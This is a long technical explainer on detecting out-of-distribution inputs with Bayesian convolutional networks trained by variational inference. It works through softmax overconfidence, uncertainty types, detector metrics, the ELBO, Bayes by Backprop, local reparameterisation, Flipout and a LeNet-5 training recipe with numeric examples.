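# Out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian convolutional neural networks trained by variational inference

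## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and why a Bayesian network might serve as one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source as its training data. It matters when a model is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car in novel driving conditions and a medical-image classifier that receives scans from a hospital with different protocols. One family of detectors uses Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each. The user draws several networks from that distribution, runs them all on the same image, and flags the image as possibly OOD if their predictions differ. Networks for images are usually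 convolutional, and variational inference, an optimisation-based method, makes training them computationally feasible.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel started from the problem that ordinary classifiers often fail without any outward sign.

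### Confidence about an image of no known class

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes. Its last layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1 for every image, with no share for "none of the above". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network trained only on cats and dogs that is given a picture of an airplane. If some feature of the airplane happens to separate cats from dogs, the logits might be 5 for cat and 2 for dog. The probability of "cat" would then be $e^5/(e^5 + e^2) \approx 148.4/155.8$, or about 95%. Logits of −5 and −8 would give the same 95%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An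 image that shows very little of either animal can therefore get the same confident label as a clear photograph of a cat.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this effect in a handwritten-digit classifier trained on MNIST, a standard dataset. The largest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability, averaged 91% on images of random noise, 92% on letters in printed typefaces, and 86% on digits the network got wrong. It is therefore a misleading measure of confidence. But it tends to be higher for correctly classified digits than for noise or letters, so it became the usual baseline for OOD detection.

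An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. In this report, a higher score means the input is more likely to be out-of-distribution, so the detector flags inputs that score above the threshold.

### Why there is no agreed definition

Informally, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that there is no universal mathematical definition of OOD, and that without one nobody can derive a guarantee that a detector works.

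One possible definition counts an input $x$ as OOD if its probability density $p(x)$ under the in-distribution data falls below some cutoff. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, has a similar definition, based on arbitrarily small density under the reference distribution. But density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input, as *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) mentions. For example, if the brightness $x$ of an image lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, dark images are rare, and a cutoff of 0.5 flags the darkest ones. If we record $x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the same cutoff flags nothing, even though the images haven't changed.

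Li and colleagues also object to flagging an input as OOD only because it is rare under the in-distribution density. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, so it depends on the unknown source as much as on the known one. In their one-dimensional example, in-distribution values follow a normal curve centred on 0, and OOD values follow the same curve centred on 2. A rule based on rarity alone would flag a value of −3, which is rare under the first curve. But that value is about 3,000 times rarer under the second curve, so it is almost certainly in-distribution.

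Another candidate is the support, the set of inputs to which the in-distribution source gives any probability. Changing coordinates does not affect whether an input belongs to it. But D'Angelo and Henning observe that a little noise may be enough to push an ordinary photograph off the set of natural images, and probably no one would want a detector to flag that photograph. Perfect detection is also impossible in general where the supports of the two sources overlap.

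According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers call an image out-of-distribution when its class is absent from the training labels. Li and colleagues call this a semantic shift and contrast it with a covariate shift, where the label still applies but the appearance has changed, as when typed digits replace handwritten ones. Whether a detector should flag a typed 7 depends on whether the user wants a warning or only a correct answer, so the survey leaves the definition to the application.

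Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by training on one image dataset and treating a different one as OOD. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour photographs, a picture of a house number is far-OOD because it plainly does not resemble the training data. A picture from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, is near-OOD. A result on one pair of datasets may not hold for another.

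### From one set of weights to a distribution

A convolutional network detects patterns with filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three, that slide across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, so the same filter responds to the same edge or corner wherever it appears. Later layers apply more filters to the results, and the last layer produces the logits. Ordinary training sets each weight to a single value so that the network fits the labelled images well.

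Usually many different settings of the weights fit them about equally well, and a Bayesian convolutional network (Bayesian CNN) is a way of keeping more than one of them in play. The starting point is the prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which weights $w$ are plausible before any data come in. The training set $\mathcal{D}$, made up of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, then moves probability towards weights that predict the labels well. The outcome is the posterior:

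$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

To classify a new image $x^*$, the Bayesian method averages the predictions of all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Neither the posterior nor this integral can be computed exactly for a modern network. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (Borras, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative, variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. The user then draws weight samples from this distribution. Each weight sample is a complete set of weights and so defines one ordinary network. Averaging the class probabilities over, say, a hundred weight samples approximates the integral.

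### The blurred digit and the shoe

The average alone is not enough for OOD detection, because a prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", just as they would for the coin. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land. Aleatoric uncertainty, as with the coin, comes from chance or ambiguity in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can in principle reduce it.

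Suppose a digit classifier is given a blurred digit that could equally well be a 4 or a 9. Every weight sample assigns 50% to each, and so does their average. More training images would not help, since the information is missing from the picture. Now suppose the same classifier is given a photograph of a shoe, and half of the weight samples assign 100% to 7 while the other half assign 100% to 2. The average is again 50% for each of two digits, so it does not distinguish the shoe from the blurred digit. The spread between the samples, however, is zero for the blurred digit and as large as two classes allow for the shoe. A detector meant to catch shoes and leave blurred digits alone has to use that spread, and mutual information is the standard score for it.

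Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested much the same contrast in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They added deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST, trained ordinary networks on the mixture, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes, was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For clothing it took arbitrary values that overlapped with those of the digits. They also note that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for an image that the data source could never produce, because calculating the chance that a shoe is a 7 rather than a 2 would mean dividing zero by zero.

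The meanings of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are less settled than the example suggests. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty, considers a case in which only two models remain possible and they contradict each other completely. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models could still explain the data. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two words cannot cover all the quantities that researchers attach to them. For OOD detection, the relevant sense is disagreement between weight samples, which has the advantage of being computable.

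### The disagreement hypothesis

The method depends on the hypothesis that networks fitting the training data equally well make similar predictions on familiar inputs and different predictions on unfamiliar ones.

Weights that mislabel many training images have little posterior probability, so networks sampled from the posterior must give similar predictions on the training data and, if the network generalises, on new images from the same source. The argument that they will disagree on unfamiliar inputs is weaker, because the training data do not directly constrain predictions there, so the samples can differ but do not have to.

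There is some evidence that networks trained on the same data disagree about OOD inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues found that different networks can give low, high or intermediate softmax entropy for the same OOD image. In a small demonstration with five networks and a one-dimensional input, the entropy of any single network was unreliable in the region without training data, whereas the mutual information across all five was high only there. However, these networks were trained separately, and samples from a variational posterior with one Gaussian per weight may well differ less because they all lie around a single solution.

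D'Angelo and Henning state the hypothesis explicitly in order to question it, arguing that Bayesian inference has no built-in connection with OOD detection, even when the inference is exact. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise reject the general claim that epistemic uncertainty must grow with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues instead object that weight samples, however well drawn, measure uncertainty about which known label to assign rather than about where the image came from. The hypothesis therefore needs testing separately for each type of network and each type of unfamiliar input.

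### How to measure a detector

Testing a detector requires images from known sources. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that accuracy is a poor measure because, if nearly all inputs are in-distribution, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. Two error rates are more informative. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag.

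Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten images:

- in-distribution: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60
- OOD: 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

With a threshold of 0.50, it flags one of the five in-distribution images (0.60), a false-alarm rate of 20%. It lets through two of the five OOD images (0.15 and 0.40), a miss rate of 40%. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
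|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 60% |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%. The ten scores here form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image. The OOD image with 0.15 scores higher than two in-distribution images, those with 0.40 and 0.55 score higher than four each, and those with 0.70 and 0.90 score higher than all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 80%.

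A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a troublesome error rate. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained a small Bayesian CNN on 5,000 images of digits and used mutual information to detect images of clothing. The AUROC was 93.75%, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the clothing, the detector also flagged 21% of the digits. Raina and Schmah call this 21% the FPR95, for "false-positive rate at 95%". Li and colleagues use almost the same abbreviation for the miss rate at the threshold that lets 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. Their average of over 60%, for softmax-type scores on networks trained on the large ImageNet collection, means that most OOD images went undetected.

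Borras and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty with a variational network trained on clear and ambiguous digits. The network was fully connected, not convolutional, and they drew 100 weight samples for each test image. At full numerical precision, the AUROC for telling ambiguous digits from clear ones was 97.0%. For telling clothing from digits of either kind, the test relevant to the disagreement hypothesis, it was 84.7%, meaning that a random clothing image scored below a random digit in about 15 of 100 pairs.

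## Training a convolutional network by variational inference

Disagreement between weight samples can flag an unfamiliar image only if the samples come from a sensible distribution. The distribution learned in training, $q(w \mid \theta)$, has an independent Gaussian for each weight, which is called the mean-field approximation. Training adjusts $\theta$, the means and spreads of these Gaussians, to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$.

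### The evidence lower bound

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log q - \log p$ over draws from $q$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. By Bayes' rule the posterior is $p(w)\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)/p(\mathcal{D})$, and substituting this into the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w \mid \theta) - \log p(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] + \log p(\mathcal{D})$$

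The troublesome part is $p(\mathcal{D})$, the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights the prior allows. It does not depend on $\theta$, however. Moving it to one side leaves

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})]$$

The last term is never negative, so the bracketed quantity never exceeds the log evidence, $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, and is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Because the left side is fixed, any increase in the ELBO reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015, *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*). The optimiser can therefore approach the posterior without computing it.

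A toy case with only two weight settings, A and B, shows the trade-off. Suppose each has a prior probability of 0.5, and the training labels have probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Then $p(\mathcal{D}) = 0.5$, its natural logarithm is −0.693, and the true posterior probability of A is 0.8.

| Probability $q$ gives to A | Expected fit | Divergence from prior | ELBO | Divergence from posterior |
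|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.223 | 0.693 | −0.916 | 0.223 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.193 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.223 |

The first row corresponds to ordinary training, which keeps the best setting and drops the other. This gives the best fit, but the divergence from the prior lowers the ELBO by more than the better fit raises it. The ELBO is highest at the true posterior, where it equals the log evidence.

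### One step of Bayes by Backprop

The expectation in the ELBO is over all the weights, so training has to estimate it from random draws. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced the usual algorithm for this, Bayes by Backprop. It stores two numbers per weight, a mean $\mu$ and a spread parameter $\rho$. The standard deviation is the softplus of $\rho$, $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which is positive for any $\rho$. At $\rho = -5$, for example, $\sigma$ is about 0.0067.

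One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number $\epsilon$ for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Set each weight to $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$.
3. Run the resulting network on training images and compute the loss $f = \log q(w \mid \theta) - \log p(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
4. Compute the gradients below and subtract a small multiple of them from $\mu$ and $\rho$.

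$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1 + e^{-\rho}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$$

The second step makes it possible to compute gradients with respect to $\mu$ and $\rho$. All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, which does not depend on $\mu$ or $\rho$, so the sampled weight is a differentiable function of both. Both updates use $\partial f/\partial w$, the gradient that standard backpropagation already computes.

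Take a weight with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\rho = -5$, under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If the draw is $\epsilon = 1.5$, the weight becomes about 0.210. Suppose backpropagation finds that the data part of the loss has gradient −12 at that value, meaning that a larger weight would fit the labels better. The prior contributes $0.210/0.1^2 \approx 21$ in the opposite direction, and the terms from $\log q$ cancel, so $\Delta_\mu \approx 9$. For the spread parameter the same formulas give

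$$\Delta_\rho = \left(-\frac{1}{0.0067} + 1.5 \times 9\right) \times 0.0067 \approx -0.91$$

With a step size of 0.001, the mean falls from 0.200 to 0.191 and $\rho$ rises from −5 to −4.9991. A standard deviation that starts small can be slow to change, and here it grows by about 0.000006, less than a thousandth of the change in the mean.

Blundell and colleagues compute the whole loss from the sampled weights, so they can use priors for which the divergence has no exact formula. They found that using the exact formula when there is one worked neither better nor worse.

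The network is trained on batches of images. The data term of the loss covers one batch, but the divergence applies to the whole network, so with $M$ batches, each batch's loss should include $1/M$ of the divergence. Adding the full divergence to every batch would count it $M$ times in each pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues also had success with an uneven split, in which the first batch of each pass gets about half of the divergence, the next a quarter, and so on. Kingma and colleagues instead scale the batch's data term up to the size of the full training set and use the full divergence.

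### How large the divergence is

For a Gaussian $q$ and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the divergence for one weight is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

For the weight in the example, with $\mu = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.0067$ and $\sigma_p = 0.1$, the KL divergence is $2.70 + 2.00 - 0.50 \approx 4.2$ nats. The 2.70 comes from the approximate posterior being about fifteen times narrower than the prior, and the 2.00 comes from its mean lying two prior standard deviations from zero.

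The divergence is summed over all weights, so at 4.2 nats each, a million weights contribute 4.2 million nats. The data term is much smaller. A classifier that assigns 10% probability to each of CIFAR-10's ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per image, or 115,000 nats over the 50,000 training images. Learning can reduce the data term by at most that amount compared with uniform guessing.

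If training maximises the unmodified ELBO, the total divergence at the optimum can be at most about 115,000 nats, enough for about 27,000 weights at 4.2 nats each. That is less than 3% of the weights in a network of a million, and the rest would have to stay much closer to the prior. Many practitioners therefore multiply the divergence by a factor below 1, although the resulting objective is no longer the ELBO.

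### Sampling activations instead of weights

One weight sample per batch makes the gradients noisy, because every image in the batch meets the same random weights and their errors do not average out. If $L_i$ is the data term for image $i$ and the batch has $B$ images, the variance of the batch average is

$$\frac{1}{B}\mathrm{Var}[L_i] + \frac{B-1}{B}\mathrm{Cov}[L_i, L_j]$$

Only the first part, which comes from the variance, shrinks as the batch grows. With a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.1 and 256 images, the total is about 0.104, and nearly all of it comes from the covariance. Without the covariance, the total would be about 0.004.

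Sampling the weights separately for each image would remove the covariance, but it would take much more computation. In an example from Kingma and colleagues, a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need a million random numbers per image. Their local reparameterisation trick samples the layer's activations (its outputs before the nonlinearity) instead of its weights, which takes only 1,000 random numbers per image. This works because the weights affect the loss only through the activations. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so the program can compute each activation's mean and variance and sample it directly.

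"Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick" measured gradient variance in a fully connected digit classifier trained with batches of 1,000 images. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), the variance in the top layer was 49,000 with one weight sample per batch, 14,000 with one per image, and 7,800 with the local reparameterization trick, which samples activations instead of weights. An epoch took 1,635 seconds with a separate weight sample for each image and 7.4 seconds with sampled activations.

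### Two convolutions in place of one

Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki (2019), in *A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference*, apply the trick to convolutional layers. *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) has the same construction. For a layer with input $x$, the activations are

$$b = x * \mu + \epsilon \odot \sqrt{x^2 * \sigma^2}$$

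where $*$ is convolution and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The first convolution slides the filter of means over the input, as an ordinary network would. The second slides the filter of variances over the squared input. The layer then adds Gaussian noise of the right size at each position.

A filter with two weights is small enough to work by hand. Let the means be 0.5 and −0.3 and the standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, and let the filter lie over two pixels with values 2 and 1. Then

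- mean: $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-0.3) = 0.7$
- variance: $2^2 \times 0.1^2 + 1^2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$

The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$. If the random draw is 0.5, the activation is $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.28 \approx 0.84$.

Some details in the guide are unreliable. Its background section describes training as maximising the divergence from the prior, which has the sign backwards, though the cost function given later is correct. Its layer formula also writes the variance as $\alpha\mu^2$, with $\alpha$ learned separately for each weight. This ties the spread to the mean, so a weight with $\mu = 0.001$ would need $\alpha = 10{,}000$ to be as uncertain as a prior with standard deviation 0.1. Elsewhere in the guide, and in the recipe further on, the spread comes from softplus and doesn't depend on the mean.

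### What separate noise does to a shared filter

A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so if a sampled weight is too large, it is too large everywhere, and the errors in the activations are correlated. The two-convolution layer samples new noise for each position, which removes this correlation. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) point out in *Flipout* that the local reparameterization trick, in its exact form, applies only to fully connected networks without weight sharing.

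The example above is easily extended to check how much this matters. Let the next pixel in the row be 3, so that after one step the filter lies over pixels with values 1 and 3. The second activation has mean $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$ and variance $1 \times 0.01 + 9 \times 0.04 = 0.37$. Because both activations use the same two weights, their covariance is

$$2 \times 1 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 3 \times 0.04 = 0.14$$

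That is a correlation of 0.81, which the layer with separate noise replaces with zero. Each activation still has the correct mean and variance on its own, but anything that combines them does not:

| Quantity | Variance with a shared filter | Variance with separate noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two activations | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Difference between them | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The error grows with the number of positions averaged. In a uniform grey area every patch is the same, so a shared filter shifts all the activations by the same amount, and averaging doesn't remove the shift. With separate noise at each position, the shifts largely cancel, so over 100 positions the standard deviation of the average is ten times too small.

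A layer with separate noise in effect processes the image as a locally connected network would, with each position having its own filter. These filters share their means and variances but not their actual values. *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) compares locally connected networks with convolutional ones. In a convolutional network, weights at different positions are identical if they join the same channels at the same displacement, whereas in a locally connected network they are uncorrelated.

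Sampling noise separately at each pixel biases the ELBO estimate during training, by an amount that depends on the network, and many users accept this because it is faster. The problem is more serious at test time, when the detector is meant to compare complete networks. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel can cancel in the later layers and hide disagreement that sampling whole filters would have revealed. It is safer to draw each filter once per weight sample and use it across the entire image. This also takes little computation at test time because there is no gradient to estimate.

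### Flipout

Flipout, the method of Wen and colleagues, reduces the gradient noise while still perturbing the weights themselves. It makes one random draw of weight perturbations $\Delta W$ per batch and gives each image $n$ its own version of it by flipping signs:

$$\Delta W_n = \Delta W \circ r_n s_n^{\top}$$

Here $r_n$ and $s_n$ are vectors whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, and $\circ$ is element-by-element multiplication. The method requires perturbations that are independent between weights and symmetric around zero, and the mean-field Gaussian satisfies both conditions. A perturbation of −0.1 is as likely as one of +0.1, so flipping the signs doesn't change the distribution of the weights.

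The program can apply the signs without building a separate weight matrix for every image. It flips the signs of the inputs, multiplies by the shared $\Delta W$, and flips the signs of the outputs. This requires two matrix multiplications instead of one, so a step takes about twice as much computation as with a single shared perturbation. In a convolutional layer, if the signs are assigned to channels rather than positions, each image's filter is still the same at every position, and the correlation in the example remains 0.81.

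The images' perturbations are not fully independent, since they all derive from the same $\Delta W$. Wen and colleagues split the resulting gradient variance into three parts. The first is inversely proportional to the batch size, the random signs eliminate the second, and the third remains. In every network they examined, the third part was so small that the variance kept falling as the batch size grew, much as it would if each image had its own weight sample.

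### A complete recipe for LeNet-5

*Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) gives enough detail to train a Bayesian CNN on MNIST digits, starting from the code of Shridhar and colleagues. The network is LeNet-5, a small, old design. It has two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, each followed by pooling, and three fully connected layers.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Softplus |
| Prior for each weight | Gaussian, mean 0, variance 0.01 |
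| Approximate posterior | Independent Gaussian for each weight |
| Starting means $\mu$ | Random, centred on 0, variance 0.01 |
| Starting spread parameters $\rho$ | Random, centred on −5, variance 0.01 |
| Optimiser | Adam, initial learning rate 0.001 |
| Batch size | 256 |
| Epochs | 200 |
| Weight on the divergence | 0.1 |
| Training and validation split | 80% and 20% |
| Parameters kept | Saved whenever validation accuracy improves |

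The resulting network labelled 99.0% of the training digits and 98.5% of the validation digits correctly. For their experiments with 500 to 5,000 digits, Raina and Schmah kept nearly all of these settings but used a prior that mixes two Gaussians. The divergence then has no exact formula, so they used an upper bound on it instead.

With the layer sizes that Shridhar and colleagues list, LeNet-5 has 61,470 weights, not counting biases. At the start of training, the divergence averages about 2.7 nats per weight, or 166,000 nats in all. Guessing on the 48,000 training digits gives a loss of about 110,500 nats, so the divergence would be the larger term without the factor of 0.1. The factor reduces the divergence to 16,600 nats, and the loss on the labels dominates the early part of training.

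### Low accuracy and weights left at the prior

The easiest check on a trained network is to compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same design. Shridhar and colleagues found that the two were within a percentage point of each other on digits and on CIFAR-10. On the harder CIFAR-100, their Bayesian networks were two points less accurate than the ordinary ones, with 36% against 38% using the AlexNet design and 31% against 33% using the smaller LeNet-5. On MNIST, Blundell and colleagues trained a fully connected Bayesian network with 1,200 units per layer and a plain Gaussian prior. Its error was 2.04%, against 1.88% for ordinary training. A different prior reduced the error to 1.32%, so the algorithm itself was not the cause of the higher error.

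Low accuracy on the training images alone is a weaker sign that the divergence is too strong. The ordinary AlexNet reached 83% on its CIFAR-100 training images and the Bayesian one only 54%, but their accuracy on new images differed by just one percentage point in that comparison. The ordinary network had mostly memorised its training images. The divergence is probably too strong when accuracy on new images also falls. Kingma and colleagues found that dividing the divergence by three seemed to prevent underfitting in one of their methods.

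Shridhar and colleagues also halved the number of filters in the Bayesian AlexNet, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73% to 79%. They suggest that the smaller network generalises better. The gain might equally come from a smaller total divergence, and we can't tell which explanation is right because they list no ordinary AlexNet of half the size.

If the divergence term is too strong, it can pull weights all the way to the prior, which has a mean of 0 and, in the recipe above, a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight that matches the prior exactly has zero divergence and carries no information from the training data. A unit whose incoming weights all match the prior produces only noise. If it has 400 inputs of size about 1, its activation has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$, and the next layer has to learn to ignore it.

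Some weights can stay at the prior without harm. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of a trained network by their signal-to-noise ratio, $|\mu|/\sigma$, and set the lowest ones to zero. Removing 75% of the 2.4 million weights left the error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%, so most of the network was redundant. It is a problem if whole layers match the prior, or if too few other weights remain to fit the labels. Summing the divergence within each layer would reveal the first case, since a layer whose divergence is near zero has learned almost nothing.

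### Spreads that stay where they started

The opposite failure occurs when every spread stays close to zero. All weight samples are then nearly the same network, and they disagree too little to help detect out-of-distribution inputs. This failure is harder to notice because the network still classifies as well as an ordinary one.

The recipe starts each $\rho$ near −5, which gives each weight a spread of about 0.0067. The last layer has 84 inputs per class. If those inputs are of size about 1, each logit varies between weight samples with a standard deviation of only $0.0067 \times \sqrt{84} \approx 0.06$. If one logit exceeds another by 3 for some image, a two-way softmax gives 95.3%, and resampling the last layer's weights would typically change that probability by about 0.4 percentage points.

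A small spread is not wrong in itself. Suppose that, near its minimum, the total training loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$ when a weight moves by $\delta$. If the loss multiplies the divergence by $\beta$, the best spread satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{h}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a spread of 0.0067 is right for a weight with $h \approx 2{,}200$. Moving such a weight by 0.01 raises the loss summed over all 48,000 training images by only about 0.11 nats, so narrow spreads may be right for many useful weights. The formula also implies that the factor of 0.1 itself narrows the spreads, by up to a factor of about three where the data dominate.

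The redundant weights are the informative ones for this check. If $h$ is zero, the best spread is that of the prior, 0.1, which corresponds to $\rho \approx -2.25$. A well-trained network with redundant weights should have many of them near that value. If a histogram shows every $\rho$ still near −5, training stopped before the spreads settled.

Training with this recipe can end before the standard deviations settle. At 188 batches per epoch, 200 epochs make 37,600 updates. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels the small factor that slowed $\rho$ in the earlier example but does not cancel noise in the gradient. If the average gradient for some $\rho$ is only 1% of its typical size, then at a learning rate of 0.001 the parameter drifts by roughly $37{,}600 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.4$ over the whole run, and the standard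 deviation grows from 0.0067 to about 0.0098. Reaching the prior would take a drift of 2.75. Saving the parameters at the best validation accuracy can cut the time further, since accuracy may peak well before the standard deviations settle.

Some evidence suggests that spreads do move under other conditions. Shridhar and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of one randomly chosen LeNet-5 weight at five points between epochs 1 and 100. It kept shrinking even after accuracy on the digits had reached 99%. However, that weight started wide, so the plot shows that a spread can narrow but not whether one that starts at 0.0067 would widen. They later report that very small starting spreads gave equal performance and faster training, but that result concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether the spreads changed. A fair test would be to train the same network once from wide starting spreads and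 once from narrow ones. If both runs have converged to the same solution, the final spreads should match.

Blundell and colleagues fitted a noisy curve with one input and one output. Where there were no training points, the range of predictions from their Bayesian network widened, as hoped, while an ordinary network predicted one arbitrary continuation of the curve with almost no uncertainty. A network for images has far more weights, and its predictions can't be plotted as a simple curve, so the user has to compare weight samples directly, for instance by checking how often two of them give different classes.

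### Widening the last layer after training

For colour photographs, Raina trained a larger network, ResNet34, with a prior built from weights trained on ImageNet. At test time he multiplied the standard deviations in its last layer by 100 to get more variation between the samples. He did not list this step for LeNet-5. Such a large factor suggests that the last layer's trained standard deviations alone produced very little variation.

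As an illustration only, multiplying the LeNet-5 spread of 0.0067 by 100 gives 0.67, nearly seven times the standard deviation of that recipe's prior. No weight should be more uncertain after training than before it, so a spread this large cannot represent the uncertainty that remains after training. The logits would now vary by about 6 instead of 0.06. The runner-up would overtake the top logit in about 37% of weight samples for an image with a lead of 3, and in about 1% for an image with a lead of 20.

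The widened network can still be a useful detector, because it separates images whose predicted class has a secure lead from those whose lead the noise could overturn. If all weights in the last layer have the same spread, the noise in each logit is proportional to the length of the feature vector that enters the layer. Apart from the biases, the lead of one class over another is proportional to the same length. Whether the noise overturns the prediction therefore depends on the direction of the feature vector relative to the class weights. This direction is also available from an ordinary network, and the uncertainty in the earlier layers contributes no more than before.

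In practice, the factor of 100 is a detector setting that does not come from maximising the ELBO. Anyone who uses it should choose it without looking at the OOD images in the final test, and should also run the detector with factors of 1 and 10. If the detector works only at 100, its performance comes more from the added noise than from the posterior obtained by variational inference.

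## Choosing the prior and the approximate posterior

Variational inference works with many priors and approximate posteriors. The LeNet-5 recipe uses the simplest combination, a zero-mean Gaussian prior and an approximate posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The prior mostly affects weights that the labels barely constrain. These weights matter for OOD detection because they can vary between weight samples without lowering accuracy on familiar images. The approximate posterior determines how the weights can vary, and it largely determines the number of parameters and the training time.

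### A Gaussian prior centred on zero

A zero-mean Gaussian prior has one setting, its standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and the KL divergence from a Gaussian approximate posterior to this prior has an exact formula. The formula's term for the posterior mean, $\mu^2/2\sigma_p^2$, is the same penalty as weight decay in ordinary training.

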